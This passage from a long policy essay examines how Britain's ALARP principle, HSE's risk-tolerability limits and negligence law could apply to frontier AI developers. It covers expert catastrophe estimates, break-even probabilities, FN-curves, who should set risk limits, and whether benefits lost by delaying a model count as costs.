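| Williams and colleagues | Human-caused epidemic with over 100,000 deaths, if AI matches top virologists | 1.5% a year | 1 in 67 |
| Forecasting Research Institute | AI catastrophe that kills over 10% of humanity, slow progress | 0.08% by 2030 | 1 in 6,000 |
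| Forecasting Research Institute | The same, rapid progress | 1% by 2030 | 1 in 450 |
| Saeri and colleagues | Catastrophic harm from dangerous AI capabilities | 21.5% in five years | 1 in 21 |

The yearly chances differ almost 300-fold, but much of the gap arises because the estimates are for different events. Saeri and colleagues counted an event as catastrophic if it caused more than a million deaths, a financial loss of more than $100bn, or an intangible harm such as the collapse of democracy. At £2.5m a death, $100bn is equivalent to roughly 30,000 deaths, so an expert thinking of the financial loss was judging a much smaller disaster than one thinking of deaths.

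Differences in wording do not fully explain why the surveys' estimates differ. The Forecasting Research Institute also asked about any AI-driven event that kills at least 50 people or does $100bn of damage. The median expert gave this a 62% chance by 2050 and, if it happened, a one-in-four chance that it would come by 2031. Together these imply about a 16% chance of such an event by 2031, whatever the kind of harm, which is lower than the 21.5% that the other panel gave for one kind of risk over a similar period. Saeri and colleagues describe their own figures as a summary of what experts believe, not as tested frequencies, which seems the right way to read all the surveys.

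### Does the spread change the verdict?

Even the lowest chance in the table is above 1 in 12,500. A system that halved any of these risks for £100m a year would pass easily. But no single developer could halve them, because the estimates cover the whole world and everyone's AI models.

The calculation can be reversed to find how much risk the system would have to remove to justify its cost. With a factor of 10, a developer must spend £100m if this prevents at least £10m of harm, or four deaths a year on average. Righetti's central estimate is 14,000 expected deaths a year, so the system would have to remove about 1 part in 3,500 of that risk. The required reduction ranges from 1 part in 300 at the bottom of the 90% interval (1,200 deaths) to 1 part in 76,000 at the top (305,000 deaths).

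So if the system made a leading model much harder to misuse, the model's developer could not refuse it merely because the estimates differ 250-fold. The developer of a weak model might be able to refuse the system whichever of these figures is used. The share of the danger that one model adds may be easier to estimate than the total danger, because a developer can run some of the tests needed to estimate it.

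When estimates conflict, the developer must also decide how to combine them. Suppose one analyst puts the yearly chance of the invented event at 1 in a million, another puts it at 1 in 1,000, and the developer thinks each is equally likely to be right. The developer would have to pay if it used the ordinary average, about 1 in 2,000, but could refuse to pay if it used the geometric mean, about 1 in 32,000, which treats a tenfold error in either direction alike.

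The ordinary average is the correct one here because expected harm rises in proportion to probability. If the higher estimate is right, the system prevents £125m of harm a year, and a half chance of preventing that much is worth £62.5m, whatever the lower estimate is. The developer would have to install the system even if it gave the higher estimate only an 8% chance of being right. Doubt about a probability therefore tends to favour the safeguard, even without an added margin for caution.

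The most alarmed forecaster could then decide whether the developer must pay. If one forecaster put the chance of catastrophe at 1 in 10, the developer would have to pay unless it gave that estimate less than about 0.08% credence. A regulator therefore needs some way to disregard unsupported estimates. HSE's condition for taking precautions would do this, because it requires a good reason to expect serious harm. The reason could be a close similarity to a known danger, or a sound theoretical explanation that has passed peer review where necessary.

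Expertise alone doesn't make a forecast reliable. Most participants in the survey by Williams and colleagues expected AI to match the top virologists only after 2030, but OpenAI's o3 model had already done it by April 2025. The same people may be better at judging how often terrorists attack than at predicting AI capabilities, but their error was of the kind that makes a risk look further away than it is.

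### Numbers that can turn out wrong

Risk models are most useful when someone can check them. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) sets out a six-step method and applies it to AI-assisted cyber attacks. It argues for using numbers because a prediction of a "significant" increase in damage is hard to refute. If a model predicts a tenfold increase and losses stay flat, analysts can see that it was wrong and correct it.

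Ziosi and colleagues explain that in models of this kind, analysts choose typical attacks, divide each into a sequence of events, and estimate how often the attackers would succeed without AI. They then use test results to judge how much an AI model would help at each step. Cybercrime suits this approach because it is so frequent that a bad forecast should show up within a year or two. The Forecasting Research Institute notes that American victims reported nearly $21bn of losses to the FBI in 2025, more than twice the 2022 figure.

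A model of engineered pandemics gets no such correction unless one happens. Analysts can check some of the inputs, for example by testing whether AI helps science graduates in a laboratory. They can learn much less about how many people would attempt mass murder if it became easier. Ziosi and colleagues point out that there are no relevant historical data for loss of control over an AI system. They also warn that a single risk score can hide uncertainty and look more precise than it is.

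All these methods also leave out disasters that nobody has thought of. Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues (2025), in *Dark Speculation*, consider this the main limit on current risk analysis, because analysts cannot assign a probability to a disaster missing from their list. They propose that one group write detailed catastrophe scenarios and a separate group estimate their likelihood and cost, as an insurance underwriter would. Keeping the groups apart should make the writers less likely to drop a scenario because it sounds improbable. The proposal would probably produce a longer list, but Carpenter and colleagues accept that it would not remove the problem.

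The estimates therefore probably leave out some of the total risk. Righetti's figures, for example, exclude attacks by states and attacks with anthrax. Any one estimate may still be too high for the scenario it covers.

### When everyone could die

Feakins and colleagues hope that ALARP can deal with the apparently infinite severity of extinction, but an infinite loss makes every finite cost proportionate, whatever disproportion factor the regulator chooses. A developer also could not use the test to decide which safeguard to adopt first, because a very good one and a nearly useless one would both have infinite benefits. To get an answer, somebody has to put a finite limit on the severity or ignore very small probabilities.

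The simplest way to limit the severity is to count only the people now alive. The loss is then finite, at roughly £20,000 trillion (about 8.2 billion people at £2.5m each). With a disproportion factor of 10, a developer could refuse a £100m safeguard only if it reduced the yearly chance of extinction by less than about 1 in 2 billion. Nobody can estimate the chance of extinction, or a safeguard's effect on it, that precisely, so in practice the developer would still have to adopt nearly every safeguard.

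The sum itself is also a problem, because it is around 200 times what the world produces in a year. The value of preventing a fatality is meant for small reductions in risk, and it makes little sense to multiply it until the total exceeds everything people own.

Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, starts from a similar valuation and reaches a more usable answer. American policymakers value a life at about $10m, so avoiding a 1% risk of death is worth $100,000 to each person, more than a year's output per head. Spread over 20 years, that sum could justify spending about 5% of national output each year, if the spending worked. In a fuller economic model that gives no weight to future generations, Jones found that spending at least 1% a year was worthwhile in most of the cases considered.

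For comparison, Jones calculates that the United States gave up about 4% of its output during the Covid-19 pandemic in response to a mortality risk of roughly 0.3%. This shows that a country may accept a very large cost to avoid a risk of that size, but not that the country chose the right amount. Much of the lost output also came from people staying at home rather than from a policy whose cost anyone had estimated.

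These sums are for a whole society, so they do not show how much any one developer should spend. But with one per cent of American output at about $300bn a year, it is hard to call £100m grossly disproportionate if a safeguard noticeably reduces an existential risk. The estimates depend heavily on how effective safeguards are, though, and for extinction there is even less evidence about which safeguards work than about the size of the risk.

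Counting future generations would bring back something close to the infinite case, because extinction would also prevent the lives of everyone who might have been born later. Shulman and Thornley, in *Longtermism's Limited Role*, argue that a democratic government cannot base its policy on this reasoning because it would require extreme sacrifices from people today. They also think it is unnecessary, since a standard cost-benefit analysis that counts only present people already supports much more spending on preventing catastrophes. A regulator applying ALARP could likewise leave future generations out of the formula, but it would then need another reason to treat extinction as worse than the deaths of everyone alive.

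### Fat tails and very small probabilities

Writing about climate change in 2009, the economist Martin Weitzman showed that the trouble can arise even when each possible disaster is finite. If people have little data on extreme outcomes, the probabilities they should assign may fall only slowly as the outcomes get worse, a pattern statisticians call a fat tail.

Suppose, for illustration, that a disaster ten times as deadly is only half as likely:

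| Deaths | Yearly chance | Expected deaths a year |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1,000 | 1 in 1,000 | 1 |
| 10,000 | 1 in 2,000 | 5 |
| 100,000 | 1 in 4,000 | 25 |
| 1,000,000 | 1 in 8,000 | 125 |

Each row adds five times as much expected harm as the one above it, so the total would be infinite if the table never ended. The number of people is limited, so the table must end, but nearly all the expected harm comes from the last few rows, for which there is the least evidence. If a disaster ten times as deadly were instead 100 times less likely, the expected harm would shrink with each row, and the deadliest disasters would add little to the total.

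Critics, notably William Nordhaus, replied that Weitzman's result depends on special assumptions about how fat the tail is and how bad the worst outcomes are. They are right, and this dependence on assumptions is much of the difficulty for AI. Two developers with the same evidence on small accidents could reach opposite conclusions about a safeguard because they guessed differently about events neither has seen. The invented £100m example avoids this problem only because it fixes the number of deaths at 100,000.

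A regulator could stop the extremes from dominating by ignoring any probability below some cut-off. HSE already applies a rough version of this in Britain, where it does not normally expect duty-holders to consider events that are not reasonably foreseeable, such as the collapse of a well-designed and well-maintained building. But it makes an exception where the consequences would be severe enough. For instance, it thinks it proper to consider a severe earthquake at a major chemical site, because the earthquake could set off an even greater catastrophe. HSE therefore sets the cut-off aside in the very cases where it would be needed to stop infinite losses from dominating.

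A fixed cut-off would also be easy to get round. Suppose the regulator ignored yearly chances of catastrophe below 1 in 100,000. If 1,000 model releases each carried a 1 in a million chance, every developer could disregard its own risk, even though the chance of at least one catastrophe would be about 1 in 1,000. To prevent this, the regulator would have to apply the cut-off to the industry as a whole and then divide responsibility among the developers.

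Most published estimates are not tiny. Saeri and colleagues cite a forecasting tournament that put the chance of human extinction from AI this century at roughly 3%, which is about 1 in 2,600 a year if the risk is spread evenly. A developer that wanted to treat extinction as too unlikely to consider would have to explain why such forecasts are wrong by several orders of magnitude.

### Precaution without an estimate

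When HSE has dealt with unmeasurable risks, it has usually paid less attention to probability the harder it was to estimate. *Reducing risks, protecting people* describes two scales of uncertainty, one for an event's likelihood and one for its consequences. Where the likelihood is highly uncertain, HSE assumes that the event will happen and looks only at the consequences. Where the consequences are unclear, it makes an assumption about what they would be. If scientists suspect that a chemical causes cancer, for example, HSE can assume that it does and impose very strict controls.

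This assumption cannot simply go into a cost-benefit analysis. If the invented event were certain to happen every year without the monitoring system, halving its chance would be worth £125bn a year, and a disproportion factor of 10 would require the developer to spend up to £1.25 trillion a year. HSE warns that decisions based on worst cases systematically overestimate risks, alarm people unnecessarily and produce benefits at disproportionate cost.

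The assumption is more useful for choosing the type of control. A regulator could assume that someone will steal a model and try to start a pandemic with it, and then work out which barriers would stop that person. HSE wants the scenarios to be credible, and they can range from the most likely worst case to the worst case possible, depending on how uncertain the risk is. It uses this method mainly for its own decisions about rules and standards. For AI, the regulator would therefore choose the scenarios and developers would have to meet the resulting standard, which is probably better than letting each developer decide which disasters are credible.

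The precautionary principle does not remove the need to consider cost. Under the 1992 United Nations definition that HSE quotes, a lack of full scientific certainty is no excuse for postponing "cost effective measures", so someone still has to decide which measures are cost effective.

The comparison is easy for cheap measures. Suppose a filter costs £100,000 a year and, like the monitoring system, halves the chance of an event that kills 100,000 people. With a disproportion factor of 10, its break-even probability is 1 in 12.5 million a year. Even without an estimate, a developer can see that it could never prove the risk is lower than that. HSE accepts a simple comparison of costs and benefits in many cases, and a few lines of arithmetic would be enough here.

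A developer can also rank its safeguards by how much risk they remove per pound without knowing the probability of a catastrophe. Suppose one safeguard costs £10m and removes 20% of a risk, while another costs £100m and removes half. The first removes 2% of the risk per £1m, and the second removes 0.5%. The first ranks higher whether the chance of catastrophe is 1 in 100 or 1 in a million, because the same probability multiplies both benefits and cancels out.

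The developer cannot tell from the ranking when to stop adding safeguards. Once the developer has removed 20% of the risk, the £100m safeguard can halve only the remaining 80%, so its break-even probability rises from 1 in 12,500 to 1 in 10,000. Each safeguard makes the next one a little harder to justify, and at some point the developer again needs at least a rough estimate of the probability.

HSE does not accept an absence of evidence of risk as evidence that there is no risk, although it gives some weight to a thorough search that keeps finding nothing. By that standard, one round of passed tests for dangerous abilities gives a regulator little evidence that a model is safe. HSE adds that frequent inspections may tell an engineer more about a component's chance of failing, but do not reduce it unless somebody repairs the component. Likewise, an AI developer could spend a great deal on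 evaluations without making its model any less dangerous.

### Should developers have to give a number anyway?

A developer could follow all this advice without saying how dangerous it thinks its model is. Collman, Rogero and Brewer call this unacceptable in *Existing Safety Frameworks Imply Unreasonable Confidence*, which they wrote for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an organization that studies the dangers of advanced AI. They reviewed the safety frameworks of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI, and found that none had a process for estimating the probability of catastrophe before and after safeguards. The versions they reviewed date from March 2025 or earlier, and OpenAI, for one, replaced its framework in April 2025.

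Collman and colleagues mainly object that the companies list dangers they can foresee, guard against those, and then write as if little else could go wrong. For example, Anthropic recognised in its framework that highly persuasive models might be dangerous, but left them out of its commitments because nobody understood the capability well enough. Collman and colleagues reply that not understanding the risk is no reason to leave it out, though a low estimate of it would be. HSE's policy supports them, since it calls for stricter measures as uncertainty grows.

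They want each developer to publish its estimate of the total risk, the reliability of its safeguards, the chance that its tests will miss something, and the most residual risk it would accept. Even a guess, such as a 5% chance of catastrophe through an unanticipated route, would be better than no estimate, because a 20% chance of disaster calls for very different action from a 2% or 0.2% chance.

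There are two fair objections to making a company publish a number. The company can choose one that justifies what it already wanted to do, and readers may trust the number more than they should. On the first objection, Collman and colleagues argue that people can criticise a published number but can do little with a belief that a company keeps to itself. On the second, a wide range with an explanation would mislead fewer people than a single figure.

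Break-even probabilities would give Collman and colleagues part of what they want. A developer that refuses the £100m monitoring system has in effect claimed that the yearly chance of the event is below 1 in 12,500, and a regulator could require it to state and defend that claim. But adopting every safeguard implies no such claim, and the remaining risk could still be enormous.

Their own test also differs from ALARP, because they would halt any approach whose total risk exceeds its expected benefits, whereas ALARP compares the cost of each further safeguard with the risk it would remove. They believe that anyone who builds superintelligence with current understanding will most likely cause a disaster, so unsurprisingly they care more about the total risk. A reader who thinks the risk is far smaller could still accept their argument for publishing estimates.

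A rough probability estimate is more useful for some decisions than for others. If estimates of the invented event's yearly probability were 20%, 2% and 0.2%, all three would be well above the break-even probability of 1 in 12,500, so the developer would have to install the £100m system whichever was right. If a measure with the same effect cost £10bn a year, the break-even probability would be 0.8%. The developer would then have to adopt it at 20% or 2% but could refuse at 0.2%. A long delay to a leading model might well cost that much, depending on which losses count.

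## When should an AI risk be refused whatever it costs to reduce?

A developer can use a break-even probability to decide whether the next safeguard is worth paying for, but not whether the risk that remains after every worthwhile safeguard is tolerable. HSE addresses this by setting an upper limit on tolerable risk, above which it normally rules out an activity whatever its benefits. An equivalent limit for AI would prevent a developer from releasing a model that was too dangerous, even if the developer had already adopted every reasonably practicable safeguard.

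### A regulator's limit and a legal duty

The duty to reduce risk so far as is reasonably practicable is law. The upper limit, as Fingleton points out, is mostly policy that HSE and ONR have adopted for themselves. A company therefore commits no offence under the general duties merely by exceeding it. If the company could prove that it had done everything reasonably practicable, it would have a defence in court, but the regulator would still consider the risk unacceptable. (Two of ONR's limits, on the yearly radiation dose to workers and to the public, are also legal limits.)

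The policy is not absolute. The July 2026 consultation draft of ONR's *Safety assessment principles for nuclear facilities* tells inspectors that ONR's risk framework has no legal status. An existing site may keep running above a limit if its operator can show that nothing more is reasonably practicable in the short term and has a clear plan to reduce the risk later. Otherwise, inspectors should consider shutting the site down or restricting its work. ONR's policy is that new facilities should meet the limits from the start.

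HSE makes a similar distinction when it advises on new housing near chemical plants. Refusing permission for unbuilt houses is cheap compared with making an existing plant safer. A frontier model is easiest to refuse before release, when no business depends on it and nobody outside the company has a copy. A regulator that waited until millions of people used the model would face much the same difficulty as ONR has with an old reactor. If the developer had published the weights, the regulator could not withdraw the model at all.

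HSE sets a limit mainly because comparing costs with benefits puts no ceiling on risk. It believes society regards some risks as unacceptable because harm is too likely, and others because the consequences are too extreme "however small the likelihood". It has also supported bans that do not depend on a numerical limit. Britain banned the manufacture and use of 2-naphthylamine, a potent carcinogen, in 1967 because workers' exposure was so hard to control. But industry had alternatives to that chemical, and it is less clear what would replace a withheld AI model.

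### Accidents that kill many people

HSE derived its limit for large accidents from the case of Canvey Island on the Thames, where a cluster of industrial plants stood close to people's homes. Parliament discussed reports on the danger, and ministers decided that, after improvements, the risk was just tolerable. Under HSE's limit, the risk of an accident killing 50 or more people at any single major industrial site is intolerable if its estimated frequency is above 1 in 5,000 a year.

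Regulators compare such risks with a frequency-number curve, or FN-curve, which shows how often accidents kill at least N people. Suppose a site could have three kinds of accident:

| Accident | Deaths | Yearly chance | Yearly chance of at least this many deaths |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Fire | 5 | 200 in 100,000 | 225 in 100,000 |
| Explosion | 60 | 15 in 100,000 | 25 in 100,000 |
| Gas release | 200 | 10 in 100,000 | 10 in 100,000 |

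Plotting the last column against the number of deaths gives the site's FN-curve. HSE's limit of 1 in 5,000 is the same as 20 in 100,000. The explosion and the gas release are each below it, but together they have a 25 in 100,000 chance of killing 50 people or more, so the site is over the limit. The operator could bring the site down to the limit by cutting the chance of an explosion to 10 in 100,000.

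For AI, this way of counting would stop a developer from splitting one large risk into several small ones. Deaths from an engineered virus and deaths from a cyberattack on a power grid would go on the same curve. Ziosi and colleagues find that developers' safety frameworks mostly judge each risk separately and don't state the total.

### Extending the line to a million deaths

A limit at 50 deaths does not distinguish between a site that could kill 60 people and one that could kill 60,000. To do that, a regulator has to draw a line through HSE's point and decide how steeply it falls. The permitted yearly frequency for N or more deaths is then:

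1/5,000 × (50 ÷ N)^s

Here s is the slope. With a slope of 1, an accident ten times as deadly must be ten times as rare. With a slope of 2, it must be 100 times as rare, which reflects a special aversion to very large disasters. *Reducing risks, protecting people* does not give a slope, so both values are assumptions.

| Deaths | Permitted yearly frequency, slope 1 | Permitted yearly frequency, slope 2 |
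| --- | --- | --- |
| 50 or more | 1 in 5,000 | 1 in 5,000 |
| 1,000 or more | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 2 million |
| 100,000 or more | 1 in 10 million | 1 in 20 billion |
| 1 million or more | 1 in 100 million | 1 in 2 trillion |

At a million deaths, the choice of slope changes the limit by a factor of 20,000. Nobody could show that a model met the stricter limit, and probably nobody could show that it met the looser one.

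The starting point is also open to doubt. HSE warns that its criterion applies directly only to major industrial sites and may not be valid even for a burst dam or a crush at a sports stadium. In its draft, ONR limits accidents that kill 100 or more people to 1 in 100,000 a year, which is five to ten times stricter than either line would give. Other limits differ far more. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) cites a survey which found that, for 1,000 deaths, the British limit for transporting dangerous substances was 1 in 10,000 a year, while a Swiss limit for fixed installations and tunnels was 1 in a billion.

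Even the looser line would be extremely demanding for AI. The median expert in the survey by Williams and colleagues expected AI that matched top virologists to add 1.2 percentage points to the yearly chance of an epidemic with over 100,000 deaths. The looser line permits 1 in 10 million, so a model that caused more than about 1/120,000 of that increase would exceed it. If the experts are even roughly right, a regulator using this line would have to refuse most leading models unless their safeguards were nearly perfect.

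Some people would welcome that result, but a limit for AI needs its own justification. HSE's criterion reflects what ministers would tolerate from one group of plants for the sake of what those plants produced. It is weak evidence of what people would tolerate from a technology that more than a billion of them use.

### An absolute limit on top of ALARP

Koessler and colleagues at the Centre for the Governance of AI were early to consider such a limit for frontier models. They explain that many industries set an upper and a lower risk threshold, as HSE does, and apply ALARP between them. The cost of safeguards therefore affects what a company must do between the thresholds, but not where the upper threshold lies.

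Their best argument for a risk threshold is that it commits a company in advance. A developer that has spent heavily on a model has a strong incentive to decide afterwards that the risk it measured is acceptable. A threshold also applies the same standard to different dangers, whereas a company that sets separate capability thresholds for biology and hacking may accept far more risk from one than the other without noticing. And because a risk threshold lets developers choose their safeguards, they have a reason to invent cheaper ones.

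The main argument against a strict limit is that risk estimates are too poor. Koessler and colleagues also expect companies under such a limit to produce conveniently low estimates. They suggest using outside assessors, or asking different people to estimate each step of an attack so that no one can manipulate the overall figure. It is also hard to decide which harms count, since a general-purpose model contributes slightly to an enormous number of events. They would focus on single events that cause large-scale harm and have no downstream developer who could be held responsible.

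They conclude that risk thresholds should inform decisions but not determine them, at least until the estimates improve. A company would use its risk threshold to help set capability thresholds, and then rely mainly on those. If an estimate exceeded the risk threshold, the company might have to notify its board or a regulator, or run more tests. This is a sensible use of weak evidence, but much less strict than HSE's upper limit, because a developer could exceed the threshold and still release the model.

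A numerical risk limit means little without a defined scope. American rocket launches once had separate limits of 30 in a million each for debris, toxic gas and blast. Regulators later replaced them with one limit of 100 in a million for all three combined, which left the total about the same. An AI limit would likewise have to specify whether it covered one model, one company or the whole industry, since many small permitted risks can add up to a large one.

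### Numerical limits since 2024

At the Seoul summit in 2024, 16 companies promised to set thresholds at which severe risks would be intolerable unless adequately mitigated. They could define those thresholds by capabilities, by estimates of risk or in other ways, and they mostly chose capabilities.

Researchers have called for numerical limits on AI risk. Buhl and colleagues give an illustrative limit of a 1 in 10 million yearly chance of an event that kills 1,000 people or more. This is 100 times stricter than the slope-1 line from HSE's criterion and five times stricter than the slope-2 line. *A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* (2025) recommends that developers commit to a maximum level of risk, eventually expressed as probability multiplied by severity. It found that no AI developer had explicitly set such a maximum. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence*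 (2025) also aims to speed up the adoption of risk thresholds, though it accepts that estimates for rare or novel catastrophes involve debatable assumptions. It adds that thresholds should cover small harms that accumulate, which a limit on single disasters would miss.

Multiplying probability by severity loses some of what an FN-curve shows. A 1 in 100 chance of 1,000 deaths and a 1 in 100,000 chance of a million deaths both come to ten expected deaths. Against a slope-2 line, the million-death risk would be 1,000 times further over the limit. A regulator that gives extra weight to very large disasters would need a curve, or at least several limits.

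Developers have made less progress in setting precise limits. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* scored one company 0% on whether it stated its risk tolerance in numbers. The company defined severe harm as thousands of deaths or injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars of damage, but attached no probability to it. In September 2026, *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* still found that phrases such as "meaningful uplift" towards a biological weapon were too vague to enforce consistently.

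Official guidance mostly explains how to express a limit and leaves others to choose the figure. The EU's Code of Practice calls for developers to set acceptance criteria with a safety margin, in case tests are weak or safeguards fail. According to Ziosi and colleagues, the Code's example of a numerical risk matrix has "X-Y%" in place of probabilities. IEC 31010, an international standard on risk assessment, lists ALARP and a technique for estimating how much risk an organisation can bear without endangering its stability. That technique would be a poor basis for an AI limit, because most of the people a catastrophe would kill are outside the organisation.

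A campaign for "red lines" instead seeks international agreement on AI risks that nobody should be allowed to take. This is closer to the ban on 2-naphthylamine than to an FN-curve. It avoids false precision, but regulators still need a test for whether a particular AI model has crossed a line. They could adapt one from ONR's draft, under which operators should show that an accident sequence that could lead to a large or early release of radiation is either physically impossible or, with a high degree of confidence, extremely unlikely.

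### Who should set the limit?

Fingleton argues that government should define tolerable risk for nuclear power, because this requires judging how society values an activity's benefits against its dangers. He thinks regulators have had to make that judgement only because ministers failed to. Another, more practical reason is that a government can consider the gas a reactor would save the country from burning when it sets the general limit, whereas a nuclear regulator cannot when it makes an individual decision. When the UK government accepted the task, it told its expert panel not to change HSE's figures for other industries.

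The argument applies at least as strongly to AI, where the benefits and possible losses extend well beyond one industry. The Commons business committee also wants the government to make this decision.

One reason to have a regulator set the limit is that governments have interests of their own. Stirling and Johnstone, writing in Policy Brief, suspect that military needs are behind the push for looser nuclear rules, and a government competing for AI investment could be tempted to set a generous limit. ONR (2025) stressed the importance of independent assessment in its response to Fingleton's taskforce, and 39 Essex Chambers' *A "Radical Reset" or Regulatory Recalibration?* identifies a tension between direction by ministers and regulators' independence. A regulator also understands the evidence better and can revise the limit more quickly. In American aviation, the regulator sets the acceptable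 frequency of catastrophic accidents. Koessler and colleagues consider regulators the most legitimate choice for AI, and *A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* agrees, provided that regulators use a democratic process.

Developers know their models in the most detail and could set a limit now, without waiting for legislation. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) judged that the benefits of the most advanced open-source and open-weight models probably outweighed the risks they added, but warned that this could change with later models. Someone who takes a similar view of frontier models in general might reasonably prefer a company's adjustable limit to a statutory one that was wrong from the start. ONR also lets nuclear operators choose risk criteria that differ from its own, but it judges the results against its own figures, which no British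 regulator could do for frontier AI. A developer would be choosing how much danger to impose on strangers while keeping much of the profit. *A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* accepts developers' own limits, but only as a stopgap. It argues that companies already set a limit implicitly whenever they decide their safeguards are sufficient, and that outsiders could at least examine a published one.

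Specialists estimated the risk at Canvey Island, ministers decided that it was just tolerable, and HSE turned their decision into a general limit. The same division of labour could work for AI, with developers supplying much of the evidence and a regulator checking it. Ministers would then have to say publicly how large a chance of mass death they would accept, which may be one reason they have not offered a figure.

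## Do benefits lost by delaying or withholding a model count as costs?

A developer that has adopted every other reasonable safeguard can still reduce the risk from a model by delaying or withholding its release. This may require little new equipment or staff, so most of the cost is the lost benefits to the developer and other people. British safety regulators count only the developer's losses. Courts in negligence cases also consider losses to others, and the nuclear reforms could bring that approach into safety law.

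### Lost output and postponed output

In its 2004 draft checklist, HSE lets a company count only the costs it bears, not costs to members of the public. The company must, however, count every reduction in risk to its workers, the public and the wider community. So if a fertiliser plant shuts for a month to fit a safer valve, its owner counts the lost sales and the neighbours' greater safety, but not any harvest that farmers lose for lack of fertiliser.

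Even the company's own losses count only if it cannot recover them. HSE gives the example of an oil or gas platform that stops production while engineers improve its safety. The oil stays in the field and the company can sell it later, so the company has not lost the oil's value. The company may count the interest it loses by waiting, its operating costs during the work, and any extra operating costs at the end of the field's life.

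This treatment applies where a plant's life depends on how long it operates rather than on the calendar. A power station that must close on a fixed date permanently loses a month's output if it stops for a month. An AI model is in the same position if newer models will make it obsolete on the same date regardless of when it is released. But if the developer's whole series of models moves back by three months, most of the sales are delayed rather than lost.

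A company that relies heavily on lost production to argue against a safety measure should also show that it could not avoid the loss, for example by doing the work during planned maintenance. An AI developer could similarly run extra safety tests while it prepares the rest of a launch.

### A three-month delay

Suppose that a three-month delay would let a developer repair a model's safeguards and so prevent an average of £125m of harm. (Any real figure would be much less certain.) With a disproportion factor of 10, the developer must wait unless waiting costs more than £1.25bn. It had expected to earn £2bn in those three months, so if losing those earnings counts as a cost, it does not have to wait.

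If those sales are gone for good, the delay costs 16 times its benefit and the developer may refuse. If its customers simply buy three months later, the developer loses only the interest, at the 3.5% a year that HSE uses for costs:

£2bn × 3.5% × ¼ = £17.5m

The developer then has to wait. But if the delay also deprives the public of £5bn of benefits, and those count as a cost, the developer can again refuse to wait.

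| Losses counted | Cost | Cost ÷ benefit | Result with a disproportion factor of 10 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Developer's revenue, lost outright | £2bn | 16 | Developer may refuse |
| Developer's revenue, three months late | £17.5m | 0.14 | Developer must wait |
| Late revenue, plus £5bn of benefits lost to the public | £5.02bn | 40 | Developer may refuse |
| Late revenue, plus £5bn of public benefits three months late | £61m | 0.5 | Developer must wait |

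The danger is the same in every row, so the result depends entirely on which losses count and whether they are permanent.

The first row probably overstates the developer's sacrifice, because HSE subtracts any savings from the cost of a measure, and a developer with no customers to serve needs less computing power. If it saved £800m that way, its net loss would be £1.2bn, or 9.6 times the benefit, and it would have to wait even though the sales were permanently lost. In the second row, the developer could add its running costs during the delay, but even £500m for salaries and idle data centres would leave the total far below £1.25bn.

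Developers would probably argue most about customers who switch to a rival permanently. HSE's draft allows only for production lost during the delay, which, read literally, excludes sales lost in later years. But HSE wrote the draft with industrial plants in mind, and a court might find this limit too harsh in a market where a company can lose its lead in a few months.

The public's losses are also partly permanent and partly temporary. A chemist who would have used the model to discover a better battery material can still discover it three months later, but a patient whose illness the model would have caught may be dead by then. If the £5bn counted as a cost, the developer could refuse the delay only if at least about £1.2bn of it, or 24%, was permanently lost.

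### Complying with the duty and getting permission

*Ways of Working*, which DESNZ published in November 2025, says much the same as HSE's draft. When regulators judge whether a duty-holder has met the ALARP duty, they consider only the risk and sacrifice associated with that duty-holder's own business. The £5bn would therefore be irrelevant to whether the developer had complied.

The regulator decides separately what to do next. ONR may let a project continue past a hold point, a stage that needs its permission, even if the duty-holder does not fully comply. In deciding, it can consider some wider factors, but only those it has the capability and authority to assess. The document's example is the effect on risk across several duty-holders. Fingleton describes how this can happen in the defence sector, where a delay to safety improvements at a dockyard could affect safe operations at sea.

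An AI regulator with similar discretion could conclude that a developer should have waited, but allow the release anyway because defenders urgently needed the model to find security flaws. The developer would still have broken its duty, however, and could not rely on those benefits as a defence in a later prosecution.

Regulators can weigh wider benefits when the law requires it. Under British environmental law, nuclear sites must use the "best available techniques" to limit pollution, and DESNZ explains that judging whether a site has complied includes considering wider social, economic and environmental factors. ALARP leaves most of these factors out because of how the duty works, not because they can't be assessed.

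### The value of an activity in negligence

Judges deciding negligence claims have long considered what the defendant was trying to achieve. In *Daborn v Bath Tramways* (1946), a case about a wartime ambulance, Lord Justice Asquith pointed out that limiting trains to five miles an hour would cause fewer accidents but would slow national life intolerably. Three years later, in *Edwards*, he described the sacrifice only as money, time or trouble.

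In *Watt v Hertfordshire County Council* (1954), a fire crew was called to free a woman trapped under a heavy vehicle. The lorry that normally carried the rescue jack was out, so the crew put the jack on an ordinary lorry, where it slipped and injured a fireman. The Court of Appeal held that the fire service had not been negligent, because saving a life justified the extra risk. Lord Justice Denning added that the fireman would have won if the accident had happened in a commercial business with no emergency. An AI company that released a model early to make money could not easily rely on this case, even if the model might also save lives.

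In *Tomlinson v Congleton* (2003), a young man broke his neck diving into a shallow lake in a public park. The council could have planted over the beaches quite cheaply to keep people out of the water. The House of Lords ruled that it did not have to, partly because families who paddled and sunbathed there safely would have lost the beaches. Under HSE's draft, the council could not have counted the families' loss. The judges also thought that adults should be free to take obvious risks with their own safety. That reasoning does not help a developer whose model endangers strangers. The claim fell under the Occupiers' Liability Act 1984, which sets a standard of reasonable care close to that in negligence.

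Similarly, section 1 of the Compensation Act 2006 allows a court hearing a claim for negligence or breach of statutory duty to consider whether requiring a precaution would prevent a desirable activity or discourage people from helping with it.

None of this applies directly to the general duties in the 1974 Act. Regulators enforce those duties with notices and prosecutions, and section 47 of the Act stops injured people from suing over a breach. A judge could still use negligence law to interpret "reasonably practicable", especially one who agreed with Lord Mance that the considerations are largely the same. If courts keep the two standards separate, a developer might defeat a claim for damages by pointing to the good its model did and still be guilty of an offence for not delaying the model's release.

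### The "desirable activity" proposal

Recommendation 8(f) of Fingleton's Nuclear Regulatory Review would change the statutory duty so that anyone deciding whether a safety measure is proportionate must consider whether it might prevent a desirable activity, "either at all, to a particular extent, or in a particular way". This closely follows the 2006 Act, except that the Act lets a court choose whether to consider the point.

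The recommendation does not define "desirable" or specify how much weight the activity should have. Almost any precaution changes how somebody does something, so a developer could invoke 8(f) against a three-month delay as easily as against a ban. But 8(f) is only one of six factors, which also include the likelihood and scale of the harm.

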